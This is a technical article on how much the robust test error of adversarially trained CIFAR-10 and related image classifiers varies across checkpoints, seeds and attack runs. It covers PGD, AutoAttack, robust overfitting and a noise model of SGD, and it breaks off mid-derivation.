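# Run-to-run variance in the robust test error of adversarially trained models

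## Adversarial training and the number used to judge it

An adversarial example is an input that has been altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. In adversarial training, the most common defence for image classifiers, the network learns from images that an attack has altered. Researchers judge the resulting network by its robust test error, the percentage of test images it misclassifies under a stated attack. A lower percentage is the usual evidence that a new training method works.

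Suppose a group compares two methods in this way. It trains one network with each, attacks both networks identically, and finds robust test errors of 47.0% and 46.5%. The second method may account for the difference of half a percentage point. But the two runs also started from different random weights and went through the training images in different orders, and the group happened to stop both at a particular epoch (number of passes through the training set). With another seed, the number that fixes all the random choices of a run, the second method might have the higher error. Gaps this small are common. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks defences on a public leaderboard, and in its 2021 standings the entries from 29th to 33rd place come from five different papers and lie within 0.49 percentage points of one another. Those standings are for CIFAR-10, the dataset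 used in most of this research, which contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing.

### The training objective and the attack inside it

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the largest loss that any permitted alteration of the image could cause. For $N$ training images the objective is

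$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, $\ell$ the loss and $\delta_i$ the alteration. The condition under the maximum means that no colour value of any pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. For CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, or eight levels on the 0-to-255 scale in which image files store colour.

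The inner maximum has no formula. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 colour values, and the loss over the permitted box around it has many separate peaks, so practitioners settle for a good alteration instead of the worst one. They find it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which in spite of its name climbs the loss. One step is

$$\delta \;\leftarrow\; \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big)$$

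The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value would raise the loss. PGD uses only its sign, so every colour value moves up or down by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection then clips any value that has moved past the limit back to it. Suppose a red value is 5/255 above the original and the step size is 2/255. If the gradient stays positive, the next step brings the value to 7/255 above the original, and the one after that would bring it to 9/255, which the projection cuts to 8/255. The attack begins at a random point in the box and usually takes ten steps of 2/255, enough to move a value across the full permitted width of 16/255. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven such steps, while Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, and Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features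 in Adversarial Training*, used ten.

After PGD alters a batch of images, the optimiser updates the weights as if the altered images were ordinary training data. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for a smooth function, the gradient at an inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the outer objective. They concede that the assumptions fail here, since common networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so they rely on experiments in which the loss on altered images fell steadily. Because the maxima are approximate, the robust training loss that a paper plots is an estimate, computed from one random start per image and a few PGD steps.

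Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) puts the total computation at about ten times that of ordinary training, which partly explains why a group might train each method only once.

### Robust test error, clean error and AutoAttack

To measure robust test error, the evaluator freezes the weights, uses the attack to alter each test image within the limit, and counts the wrong answers. Clean error is the same count on unaltered images. An image that the network gets wrong without any attack counts toward both, so robust error is never lower than clean error. Many papers, including that of Rice and colleagues, call clean error "standard error", which has an unrelated meaning in statistics.

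Ideally the count would cover every permitted alteration, but Croce and colleagues point out that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it infeasible at scale. An attack can miss an alteration that would cause a misclassification, so a measured robust test error is a lower bound on the true one. The measured error also depends on the attack used. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 50.0% of test images under seven-step PGD and 54.2% under twenty-step PGD.

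Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced two weaknesses of PGD. It keeps one step size throughout, and its success depends heavily on that choice. It also usually climbs the cross-entropy loss, and when a network puts almost all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of that loss can round to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, and the network looks robust because the attack has stalled. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings that nobody tunes:

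- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its own step size when progress slows;
- the same procedure on a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest alteration that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and uses only the network's output scores and no gradients.

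An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds. RobustBench runs the attacks in sequence, applying each one only to the images that the model still classified correctly under the earlier attacks.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks and found a higher robust error than the original papers had reported in all but one case, by more than 10 points in 13 of them. The size of the correction varies by network, which is a problem when comparing networks half a point apart. The network that Rice and colleagues released went from a reported 42% to 46.58%. A network trained with TRADES, a rival method that balances clean error against robust error, went from 43.57% to 46.92%, so the first network's lead shrank from about 1.6 points to 0.34. Some of the original lead may have come from differences between the papers' own attacks, and the TRADES network's perturbation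 limit was 0.031, slightly below 8/255. Even so, a robust test error is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used to measure it.

### A 200-epoch run and robust overfitting

A typical CIFAR-10 run lasts 200 epochs, or about 78,000 updates. Stochastic gradient descent computes each update from a batch of 128 images. The learning rate, which scales every update, starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Researchers usually save the weights at the end of an epoch as a checkpoint, and they can measure the robust test error of any saved checkpoint.

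Rice and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a large image network, on this schedule and tracked its robust test error under ten-step PGD. Shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, the error fell to 43.2%, its lowest value in the run. It then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, while the robust training loss kept falling. They called this pattern robust overfitting. Past a certain point, further training makes the network better at resisting attacks on the training images but worse at resisting the same attack on new ones. Clean error, measured on unaltered images, did not reveal the problem, since it fell slightly from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end.

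Rice and colleagues found the same pattern with TRADES and on three other image collections, where robust test error rose by 6.6 to 22.8 points for attacks that limit the change to each colour value. Gentler schedules, which lower the learning rate in small steps or along a smooth curve, gave smoother error curves that still turned upward, and their best checkpoints were worse. Wei and colleagues used the same learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150 on a smaller network and reached their best checkpoint at epoch 108. They observed a milder effect when the limit on the change was as small as 2/255, and they still consider the mechanism an open problem. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) also reports late robust overfitting with Muon, a newer optimiser that gets through the early epochs much faster.

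*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) breaks the decline down by image. Under PGD training, 10.21% of the test images withstood the attack at the best checkpoint but not at the last one; for TRADES the share was 7.32%. The network could still classify such images correctly without an attack, but it had lost the margin around them. The net rise in robust error equals this share minus the share of images that changed in the opposite direction, so the total can change modestly even when a larger share of images switch.

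Late in a run the training loss flattens, but the weights keep changing with every batch. Papers commonly describe training at this stage as converged, which is true only of the loss. The loss is an average over the training images, and a great many settings of the weights give nearly the same average. As the weights move among these settings, test images, which do not enter the loss, can switch between withstanding the attack and failing. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels in one experiment, the robust test error ranged over almost 10 points while the training error was relatively flat.

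A more drastic case comes from training against a single-step attack, which takes less compute than PGD. The network can suddenly lose nearly all its robustness to PGD, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Unlike robust overfitting, this failure is visible even on the training images when a stronger attack is used. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* examines a run in which the collapse took 75 batches. Along a straight line from an average of the weights before the collapse to the weights after it, the training loss changed by a few percent while more than two thirds of the robustness disappeared. Ten-step training may not have directions in which robustness falls so sharply with so little change in the loss, but a flat training loss does not rule them out.

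### Noise and drift

Measured robust test error can vary for several reasons even when the method stays the same. *Epoch noise* is the fluctuation around a run's trend between nearby checkpoints. *Seed noise* is the difference between runs with identical settings but different random choices of initial weights, image order, crops and flips, and PGD starting points during training.

Measured robust error varies by chance even when the network's weights are fixed. The 10,000 test images are a sample, and another 10,000 similar photographs would give a somewhat different percentage. The attack is also random, since PGD starts at a random point and Square Attack searches at random, so two evaluations of one network on the same images can produce different error counts. (RobustBench admits only networks that give a fixed output for a fixed input, so the network itself adds no further randomness.)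 There is some reason to expect the attack to contribute little variation. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. Even so, an image on which the attack barely succeeds or barely fails can still be counted differently in two evaluations. On MNIST's handwritten digits, their network had a robust error of 6.8% when the attack got one start per image and 9.6% when it got twenty. Extra starts raise the error systematically because they make the attack stronger, so only differences between evaluations with the same number of starts are noise.

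*Drift* is a trend over epochs, and robust overfitting is the main example. A simple model keeps it apart from the rest. For one method, write the measured error of the run with seed $s$ at epoch $t$ as

$$e_{s,t} = m(t) + a_s + b_{s,t} + c + d$$

Here $m(t)$ is the drift curve shared by runs of the method, $a_s$ is the lasting deviation of one seed, $b_{s,t}$ is the epoch noise, $c$ is the effect of the choice of test images, and $d$ is the effect of the attack's random choices. The sum is a simplification, because seeds may also drift at different speeds and the same test images may be easier for one network than another. A claim that one method beats another is a claim about $m(t)$. Using more seeds shrinks the average of the $a_s$ and $b_{s,t}$ terms, but it would not remove the climb from 43.2% to 51.4%.

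Most of that climb comes soon after the first cut. If it were spread evenly over the hundred epochs after the cut, it would be less than a tenth of a point per epoch, which is hard to see between neighbouring checkpoints. Because the climb is faster early on, two groups that stop ten epochs apart soon after the cut could get different errors from the same method. Readers therefore need to know whether a reported error comes from the last checkpoint, the best one, or an average of the last few.

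The standard deviation of a set of robust test errors measures how far single values typically lie from their mean. The standard error of the mean measures how far the mean would typically move if someone repeated the whole set. For independent values, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of values. Rice and colleagues report their final error as 51.4 ± 0.41, where 0.41 is the standard deviation over the last five epochs of one run. This figure reflects epoch noise and any drift within those five epochs, but it does not measure how far from 51.4% a run with another seed would land.

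## How large the fluctuations are

### Epoch noise

Rice and colleagues computed twelve such deviations, including the 0.41 points on CIFAR-10, each over the last five epochs of a single run. They also used SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They trained with PGD, with TRADES, and with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack. They limited perturbations with either an $\ell_\infty$ limit, which caps the change to each colour value, as in the training objective above, or an $\ell_2$ limit, which caps the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Each ± below is a standard deviation over five checkpoints, in percentage points.

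| Dataset | Training | Limit | Final robust test error (%) | Final clean error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | PGD | $\ell_\infty$ | 45.6 ± 0.40 | 10.0 ± 0.15 |
| SVHN | PGD | $\ell_2$ | 26.4 ± 0.27 | 7.0 ± 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | $\ell_\infty$ | 51.4 ± 0.41 | 13.4 ± 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | $\ell_2$ | 31.1 ± 0.46 | 11.0 ± 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | $\ell_\infty$ | 59.8 ± 0.09 | 12.4 ± 0.21 |
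| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | $\ell_2$ | 31.6 ± 0.18 | 9.9 ± 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | $\ell_\infty$ | 50.6 ± 0.31 | 15.0 ± 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | $\ell_2$ | 58.2 ± 0.66 | 33.9 ± 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | $\ell_\infty$ | 78.6 ± 0.39 | 45.9 ± 0.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | $\ell_2$ | 62.5 ± 0.09 | 39.9 ± 0.22 |
| ImageNet | PGD | $\ell_\infty$ | 85.5 ± 8.87 | 50.5 ± 14.32 |
| ImageNet | PGD | $\ell_2$ | 94.8 ± 1.16 | 63.2 ± 6.80 |

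Excluding ImageNet, the deviations in robust error range from 0.09 to 0.66 points, with a median of 0.35. The median for clean error is about 0.2. Robust error varied more than clean error in seven of the ten runs.

If checkpoints scatter normally around a flat trend with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, two of them differ by about 0.45 points on average. A group that stopped training a few epochs earlier could therefore easily report an error half a point different with the same method and seed. Drift from robust overfitting explains little of this scatter. If it had raised the error evenly over all the epochs after the first learning-rate cut, five successive epochs would have a standard deviation of only 0.13 points.

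A standard deviation estimated from five values is imprecise. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval around 0.41 would run from about 0.25 to 1.2, but neighbouring checkpoints are not independent, since each one starts from the weights of the last. The table therefore gives only an order of magnitude, and it does not show whether the 0.09 for FGSM is typical of the algorithm or specific to that run. The TRADES run with the $\ell_2$ limit, which has the largest deviation outside ImageNet, is also unusual. Rice and colleagues found no published settings for it and used their own, and its clean error rose from 15.7% at the best checkpoint to 33.9% at the end.

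On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the learning rate in the last five epochs is also a tenth of its value just after the first cut, when the best checkpoint usually occurs. The deviations in the table do not measure the noise at that earlier point, which may well be larger than in the last five epochs.

The ImageNet rows need more care because Rice and colleagues started from two released networks that were already trained. The $\ell_2$ network had been trained for at least 110 epochs. They found no training logs for the $\ell_\infty$ network, so its earlier schedule is unknown. Further training first lowered the $\ell_\infty$ network's robust error from 66.4% to 62.7% at the best checkpoint, then raised it to an average of 85.5%.

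A deviation of 8.87 points over five checkpoints implies that the highest and lowest of the five were at least 16 points apart. For clean error, 14.32 implies a spread of at least 26 points. The published curves obscure this spread because Rice and colleagues averaged them over ten-epoch windows, which they did not do for the smaller datasets, explaining that the raw ImageNet curves were much noisier. The $\ell_2$ network's robust error had a deviation of only 1.16 points, but that error was already 94.8% and had little room to rise, and the network's clean error still had a deviation of 6.80. Another problem with the $\ell_2$ row is that the paper gives three different values for the $\ell_2$ limit on ImageNet. Both networks were deteriorating, so I would not use these figures to estimate epoch noise in a normal ImageNet run.

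Those runs date from 2020. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) shows learning curves with large swings in a harder setting, the sparse attack, which may change only a few pixels but by any amount. The clean accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks trained against a one-step sparse attack fluctuated dramatically throughout training, even in the final phase with a low learning rate. Those networks had no robustness against a strong sparse attack, so these swings come from a defence that failed. But the paper also describes considerable fluctuation in a twenty-step version that did work.

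### Seed noise

When a group evaluates one checkpoint from each of several seeds, the spread in robust test error reflects lasting differences between the seeds, epoch-to-epoch noise within each run, and some attack noise from each evaluation.

Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, ran their method five times on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, in which the largest class has ten times as many training images as the smallest. The method first trains a teacher network on a balanced subset of the data, then trains the final network partly to match the teacher's outputs. Under twenty-step PGD, the five ResNet-18 networks had robust test errors of 77.58%, 77.77%, 77.73%, 77.88% and 77.48%, with a mean of 77.69% and a reported standard deviation of 0.15 points. Clean error varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.27 points overall and 0.68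 points on the ten rarest classes.

Cho and colleagues conclude that random fluctuations do not account for their improvement. This is convincing for most of the rival methods they tested, whose robust errors were at least 2.4 points above the five-run mean. The closest rival was adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also perturbs the network's weights during training. AWP's error under PGD was 78.15%, less than half a point above the mean, and under AutoAttack the gap was only 0.15 points (81.42% against 81.27%). The five-run table has no AutoAttack results and no repeated runs of AWP, so fluctuations could still account for the difference between the two methods. Another table in the same paper mistakenly gives the last-checkpoint figures for this setting in the best-checkpoint column, which shifts the robust error by 0.6 points, four times the deviation across seeds.

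Zhong and colleagues report larger standard deviations across seeds. They trained each of four methods three times on CIFAR-10 and evaluated the networks with Sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of sparse attacks, allowing changes to 20 pixels. Two one-step variants of their own method had robust test errors of 37.0 ± 0.7% and 37.9 ± 0.6%. Two methods that train against twenty-step attacks had errors of 34.5 ± 0.7% and 38.8 ± 0.2%. Zhong and colleagues call the ± values variances in the table's caption but standard deviations in the text. If they are variances, the standard deviations are 0.45 to 0.84 points rather than 0.2 to 0.7, a small difference.

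The two one-step variants differ only in the loss that the attack maximizes during training. Their means are 0.9 points apart, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.5, so three runs of each are too few to tell which is better. The variant with the lower mean error is 2.5 points worse than the best twenty-step method, a gap of more than four standard errors. In the paper's main table, which gives one figure per method, the second variant has an error of 37.4%, half a point below its three-run mean.

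These standard deviations are rough estimates because they come from so few runs. Assuming normally distributed errors, the 95% interval for a deviation of 0.15 from five runs is about 0.09 to 0.43. With three runs, the interval is about 0.1 to 1.3 for a deviation of 0.2 and about 0.4 to 4.4 for 0.7. The estimates of 0.2 and 0.7 are therefore too imprecise to show that one method is steadier than another.

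Neither of these experiments covers the most common setting, PGD training on the ordinary CIFAR-10 with the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit, but a tuning experiment by Rice and colleagues allows an indirect estimate. They trained a ResNet-18 with the first learning-rate cut at epoch 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100, and the best-checkpoint errors were 47.4%, 47.3%, 46.9%, 47.3% and 46.7%. A later cut seems to help slightly, but there is no obvious reason for a cut at epoch 90 to be worse than one at 80 or 100. If the true effect is linear, the scatter around the line has a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. Because this estimate relies on that assumption and only five runs, it is a rough guide to how much the error would vary between seeds.

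The spread of 0.15 points between seeds in Cho and colleagues' results is smaller than expected. Each run has its own epoch noise, so the spread between seeds at a fixed epoch should be at least as large as that noise, which was around 0.4 points in the $\ell_\infty$ runs with PGD training. The choice of checkpoint may explain part of the gap. The first of the five runs matches the best-checkpoint row of the paper's main table, which suggests that all five figures are best-checkpoint errors. The minimum of several noisy values varies less than a single value. For ten independent normal values, its standard deviation is 0.59 times that of one value, which would reduce 0.4 to 0.24. Choosing checkpoints by robust error would also help explain why clean error varied more between these seeds than robust error did. The rest of the gap could come from the different dataset and method, or from having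 only five runs.

### Attack noise

The attack's random choices probably contribute much less. Suppose the attack succeeds half the time on 100 of the 10,000 test images, depending on its random start, and its outcome on the rest is certain. The number of successes then has a standard deviation of five images, or 0.05 points of robust error. A standard deviation of 0.4 points would require 6,400 such images, which is most of the test set.

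The leaderboard of Croce and colleagues, which independently runs AutoAttack on submitted networks, offers a rough check. For the top three CIFAR-10 entries in the 2021 standings, it gave robust errors of 33.42%, 34.12% and 35.36%. The original evaluations, which combined AutoAttack with one further attack, had found 33.44%, 34.13% and 35.42%. The differences amount to two, one and six images. The additional attack presumably accounts for some of this, but even the full differences are a small fraction of the epoch noise.

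Changing the attack's code can change the measured robust error far more than changing its random seed. Rice and colleagues measured a best-checkpoint error of 42.3% for their PGD-trained network and 44.1% for their TRADES network using the PGD code released with TRADES. Their own PGD code gave 43.2% and 45.0%. The gap between the methods stayed at 1.8 points because both networks faced the same code each time. If one paper had reported 43.2% for PGD training and another had reported 44.1% for TRADES, the gap would have appeared to be 0.9 points.

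### Typical sizes by source

The table collects the sizes in percentage points of robust test error. A dash marks a combination that none of the measurements above covers.

| Source and measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch noise under PGD: standard deviation over the last five epochs of one run | 0.09–0.66 | 0.09–0.39 | 1.16–8.87 (released networks trained further) |
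| Seed noise under PGD: standard deviation between runs | about 0.24 (indirect estimate) | 0.15 (five runs, long-tailed data) | – |
| Seed noise under Sparse-AutoAttack: standard deviation between runs | 0.2–0.7 (three runs per method) | – | – |
| Seed noise under AutoAttack: standard deviation between runs | – | – | – |
| Seed noise when training includes generated images | – | – | – |
| Attack noise under AutoAttack: difference between two evaluations of one network | 0.01–0.06 (attacks not identical) | – | – |

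## Why robust error keeps moving after the training loss is flat

Epoch noise arises because the weights keep moving after the training loss flattens, and small movements change which test images the model classifies correctly under attack. For a single weight with a simple loss, a short calculation gives the exact size of the movement. Applying the result to a real network requires further assumptions, only some of which researchers have checked.

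### Why the weights keep moving

The gradient from one batch differs by chance from the gradient over the whole training set. Take a single weight $w$ whose average loss is $\tfrac12 hw^2$, a parabola with its minimum at zero. The number $h$ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as $w$ moves. The exact gradient is $hw$, but a batch gives $hw+\xi_t$, where $\xi_t$ is a chance error with mean zero and variance $s^2$, independent of the errors before it. With learning rate $\eta$, one update is

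$$w_{t+1} = w_t-\eta(hw_t+\xi_t) = (1-\eta h)\,w_t-\eta\,\xi_t$$

Each update shrinks the old displacement and adds a new error. Since the two are independent, their variances add, and the variance $V_t$ of the weight follows

$$V_{t+1}=(1-\eta h)^2\,V_t+\eta^2s^2$$

The variance stops changing when $V_{t+1}=V_t=V$. Then $V\,(2\eta h-\eta^2h^2)=\eta^2s^2$, so

$$V=\frac{\eta s^2}{h\,(2-\eta h)}$$

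This holds for $\eta h$ between 0 and 2. Above 2, each update overshoots the minimum by more than the previous displacement, and the weight diverges.

When $\eta h$ is small, $V$ is close to $\eta s^2/2h$, so a tenfold cut in the learning rate divides the variance by ten and the typical distance from the minimum by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. The cut also makes successive checkpoints more alike, because the correlation between the weight now and $k$ updates later is $(1-\eta h)^k$. An epoch on CIFAR-10 has about 391 updates, so if $\eta h$ is 0.01, checkpoints one epoch apart have a correlation of 0.02 and are practically independent. After a tenfold cut, the correlation is 0.68 and the typical difference between these checkpoints is 5.5 times smaller. The last five checkpoints of a run may therefore cover only part of the range that the weights would eventually cover.

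In this steady state, the loss exceeds its minimum by an average of $\tfrac12hV$, which is about $\eta s^2/4$ for small $\eta h$. This average is constant, so the training loss looks flat while the weight keeps moving. It also hardly depends on the curvature. The weight moves far in a direction of low curvature, but this raises the loss no more than the smaller movement in a steep direction with the same gradient noise.

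Most adversarial training uses momentum, in which each update carries over a fraction $\kappa$ of the previous one. Xu and Zhang (2024, revised 2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, prove the corresponding result for many weights. If the gradient noise lines up with the directions of curvature, the variance in direction $i$ is

$$V_i=\frac{\eta}{1-\kappa}\cdot\frac{s_i^2}{h_i\left(2-\frac{\eta}{1+\kappa}h_i\right)}$$

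Setting $\kappa=0$ recovers the one-weight formula. The usual value, $\kappa=0.9$, makes the variance about ten times larger when $\eta h_i$ is small. The proof assumes that the loss is quadratic near the current weights and that the noise has constant variance. Xu and Zhang checked the alignment in the 20 steepest directions of a CIFAR-10 network and found that it held well throughout adversarial training.

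The assumption that batch errors are independent is less realistic. An epoch normally uses each training image once, so an image that pulls the weights one way in an early batch cannot do so again until the next epoch, and the errors partly cancel. The formula therefore probably overstates the spread in directions of low curvature. It also describes movement around a single minimum, so it does not cover lasting differences between seeds, whose runs may settle in different regions.

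Gradient noise can also disappear when a network fits every training image almost perfectly, because every batch gradient is then close to zero and the weights nearly stop moving. Xu and Zhang compared ordinary and adversarial (PGD) training of a ResNet-18 on the standard 200-epoch schedule. When the second learning-rate cut lowered the rate to 0.001 at epoch 150, the ordinary network's curvature and gradient noise dropped almost to zero and stayed there. In the adversarially trained network, both had been growing since the first cut, and the largest curvature kept increasing after the second. Gradient noise can therefore still move an adversarially trained network's weights late in training.

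### How small weight changes flip test images

For a given image and set of weights, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The worst-case margin is the smallest margin over all permitted alterations of the image. If it is above zero, the model classifies the image correctly under every permitted alteration.

Suppose a change in the weights lowers every worst-case margin by a small amount $\Delta$. The images that newly fail are those whose margins lay between 0 and $\Delta$. If $p(0)$ is the density of test images at zero margin, their share is about $p(0)\,\Delta$. When the shifts differ between images but are unrelated to how close each image is to zero, the change in error is approximately

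$$\text{change in robust test error}\;\approx\; p(0)\times\text{average fall in worst-case margin}$$

If the density is 40% of the test images per unit of margin, an average fall in margin of 0.01 raises the error by 0.4 points, which is about the size of the epoch noise in the CIFAR-10 runs with PGD. If half the images instead lose 0.05 of margin and the other half gain 0.05, about 2% of the test images switch between correct and incorrect, but the error stays nearly the same because the switches in the two directions roughly cancel. Epoch noise therefore requires a shift in margin that many images share, apart from a remainder due to the finite test set.

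An attack can raise the density of margins at zero. The PGD-trained network of Rice and colleagues ended with a clean error of 13.4%, so without an attack most margins were well above zero, and zero lay in the lower tail of the distribution. Its robust error was 51.4%, so under attack zero was almost exactly at the median. If both distributions were normal with the same width, the density at zero would be nearly twice as high under attack. The measured epoch noise was 2.2 times as large for robust error as for clean error.

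The CIFAR-100 run with the $\ell_\infty$ limit does not fit this estimate. Its final clean error was 45.9% and its robust error 78.6%, so the threshold was closer to the middle of the clean margins, yet robust error still varied more. One possible reason is that an attack also makes the margins themselves more sensitive to the weights. For a small $\ell_\infty$ limit, the worst-case margin is approximately

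$$m(x)-\epsilon\sum_j\left|\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

where $m(x)$ is the clean margin and the sum runs over all 3,072 colour values. A change in the weights alters the clean margin and also the slopes in the sum. Each slope counts for little, but many small changes can add up. This remains a conjecture, since neither Rice and colleagues nor Xu and Zhang measured how margins near zero shift between checkpoints.

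The training loss hardly changes under the same movements because it is near a minimum. There, a small step raises the loss on some training images and lowers it on others by almost the same total, leaving a net change proportional to the square of the step's size. This cancellation need not hold for test images, so their average margin can change in proportion to the step size itself. For example, if one movement changes the robust test error by 0.4 points and the training loss by 0.01, a movement half as large would change the error by 0.2 points but the loss by only 0.0025. The plotted training loss is also often averaged over all the batches of an epoch, which smooths it further, while the test error is measured with the weights at a single moment.

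### Curvature and kinks in the adversarial loss

Xu and Zhang estimated the 20 largest curvatures of the robust training loss, and the gradient noise in the same directions, at every epoch. Between epochs 100 and 150 of PGD training, the largest curvatures rose about fourfold and the noise variance about twofold. They were also much larger than in ordinary training, especially at low learning rates. Both grew with the perturbation limit in runs at 2/255, 4/255 and 12/255. AWP, whose weight perturbations penalise steepness, kept both lower but left a higher training loss.

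The learning rate limits the curvature of the regions the weights can occupy. With momentum, the condition is $h_i<2(1+\kappa)/\eta$. For $\kappa=0.9$ the limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001, so each cut lets the weights enter regions of higher curvature. Xu and Zhang also offer a proof that a low adversarial loss requires high curvature, but their measurements are better evidence because the proof treats the loss as linear in the alteration and discards several terms as negligible.

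The adversarial loss is also less smooth than the ordinary one, as Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, explain. As the weights change, the most harmful alteration of an image can jump from one point of the permitted box to another. The gradient then jumps too, even if the weights have barely moved. Suppose the gradient of the ordinary loss changes by at most $L_\theta$ per unit change in the weights and at most $L_z$ per unit change in the image. For the adversarial loss $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ on one image, any two sets of weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ satisfy

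$$\|\nabla \ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1)-\nabla \ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)\|\;\le\; L_\theta\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2L_z\epsilon$$

The last term allows for the jump. It contains $2\epsilon$ because two points of the box can lie that far apart.

Jumps of this kind could keep weights moving without any gradient noise. If the loss is $c|w|$, which has a kink at its minimum, the gradient is always $c$ or $-c$. Gradient descent then moves back and forth across the minimum in steps of $\eta c$. Cutting the learning rate tenfold would shrink this movement tenfold, but it shrinks noise-driven movement only by a factor of 3.2. Whether kinks add noticeably to epoch noise in real networks is an open question. Xiao and colleagues use the inequality to study drift.

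### The drop after a learning-rate cut and the later rise

Xu and Zhang explain the fall in robust test error after the first learning-rate cut, and the climb that follows, with a bound on the robust loss for new images, averaged over the distribution of weights that training could have produced by a given epoch. The bound is the average robust training loss plus a penalty, which grows when the weights lie far from zero or when their distribution is very narrow. Expanding the training loss around a reference point gives a term that they call the curvature-weighted variance:

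$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)=\tfrac12\sum_i h_iV_i$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of curvatures and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights. The sum on the right applies when the two matrices share eigenvectors, and it adds up the one-weight increase in loss, $\tfrac12hV$, over all of those directions. Because this is an average increase caused by the movement, it is part of the trend $m(t)$. The differences between neighbouring checkpoints depend on where the weights are at each checkpoint.

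Right after a tenfold cut, the curvature and gradient noise are about the same as before, so the term soon falls roughly tenfold. The weights settle closer to the minimum, and robust loss falls on training and test images alike. A tuning experiment by Rice and colleagues agrees with this explanation. They trained a ResNet-18 at a learning rate of 0.1 for 100 epochs and then cut it to one of five values:

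| Learning rate after epoch 100 | Best-checkpoint robust error (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49.3 |
| 0.03 | 47.8 |
| 0.01 | 46.7 |
| 0.008 | 46.1 |
| 0.006 | 46.0 |

Each setting had only one run, so the difference between the last two rows may be noise. The full range of 3.3 points, however, is far larger than the likely seed noise.

Xu and Zhang attribute the later climb to growing curvature and gradient noise, which push the variance term back up while robust test error rises. This part of the explanation is weaker. In their formula, $h_iV_i$ barely depends on curvature unless the curvature is close to the stability limit, so the twofold rise in noise may matter more than the fourfold rise in curvature. They also inferred the spread of the weights from this formula rather than measuring it across repeated runs. The second cut, at epoch 150, sharply lowers the variance term again, yet robust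 test error keeps rising.

A more basic problem is that the variance term is part of the average training loss, which falls throughout. The only part of the bound that could explain a widening gap between training and test loss is the penalty, and its main component stayed roughly constant between cuts. The variance term could still matter if the test loss curves more steeply than the training loss in the same directions, but Xu and Zhang estimated only the curvature of the training loss.

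The batch-size experiments give another reason to treat noise and drift separately. Larger batches greatly reduced the gradient noise and left the curvature much the same, but the late decline in robustness became worse. If drift were simply accumulated gradient noise, the decline should have become milder.

Xiao and colleagues address the gap between training and test loss directly, through the stability of training. Imagine two runs with the same random choices, on training sets that differ in a single image. If the final weights are always close together, no single image has much influence, and the average gap between training and test loss must be small. For an ordinary convex, smooth loss and a low enough learning rate, the two runs move no further apart when they process the same image. They can separate only when one of them reaches the image that differs, which happens once in $n$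 updates on average for $n$ training images. With the adversarial loss, a jump in the gradient can push the runs apart at every update, by up to $2\eta L_z\epsilon$. Adding up the updates gives

$$\text{average gap}\;\le\;\left(2LL_z\epsilon+\frac{2L^2}{n}\right)\sum_t\eta_t$$

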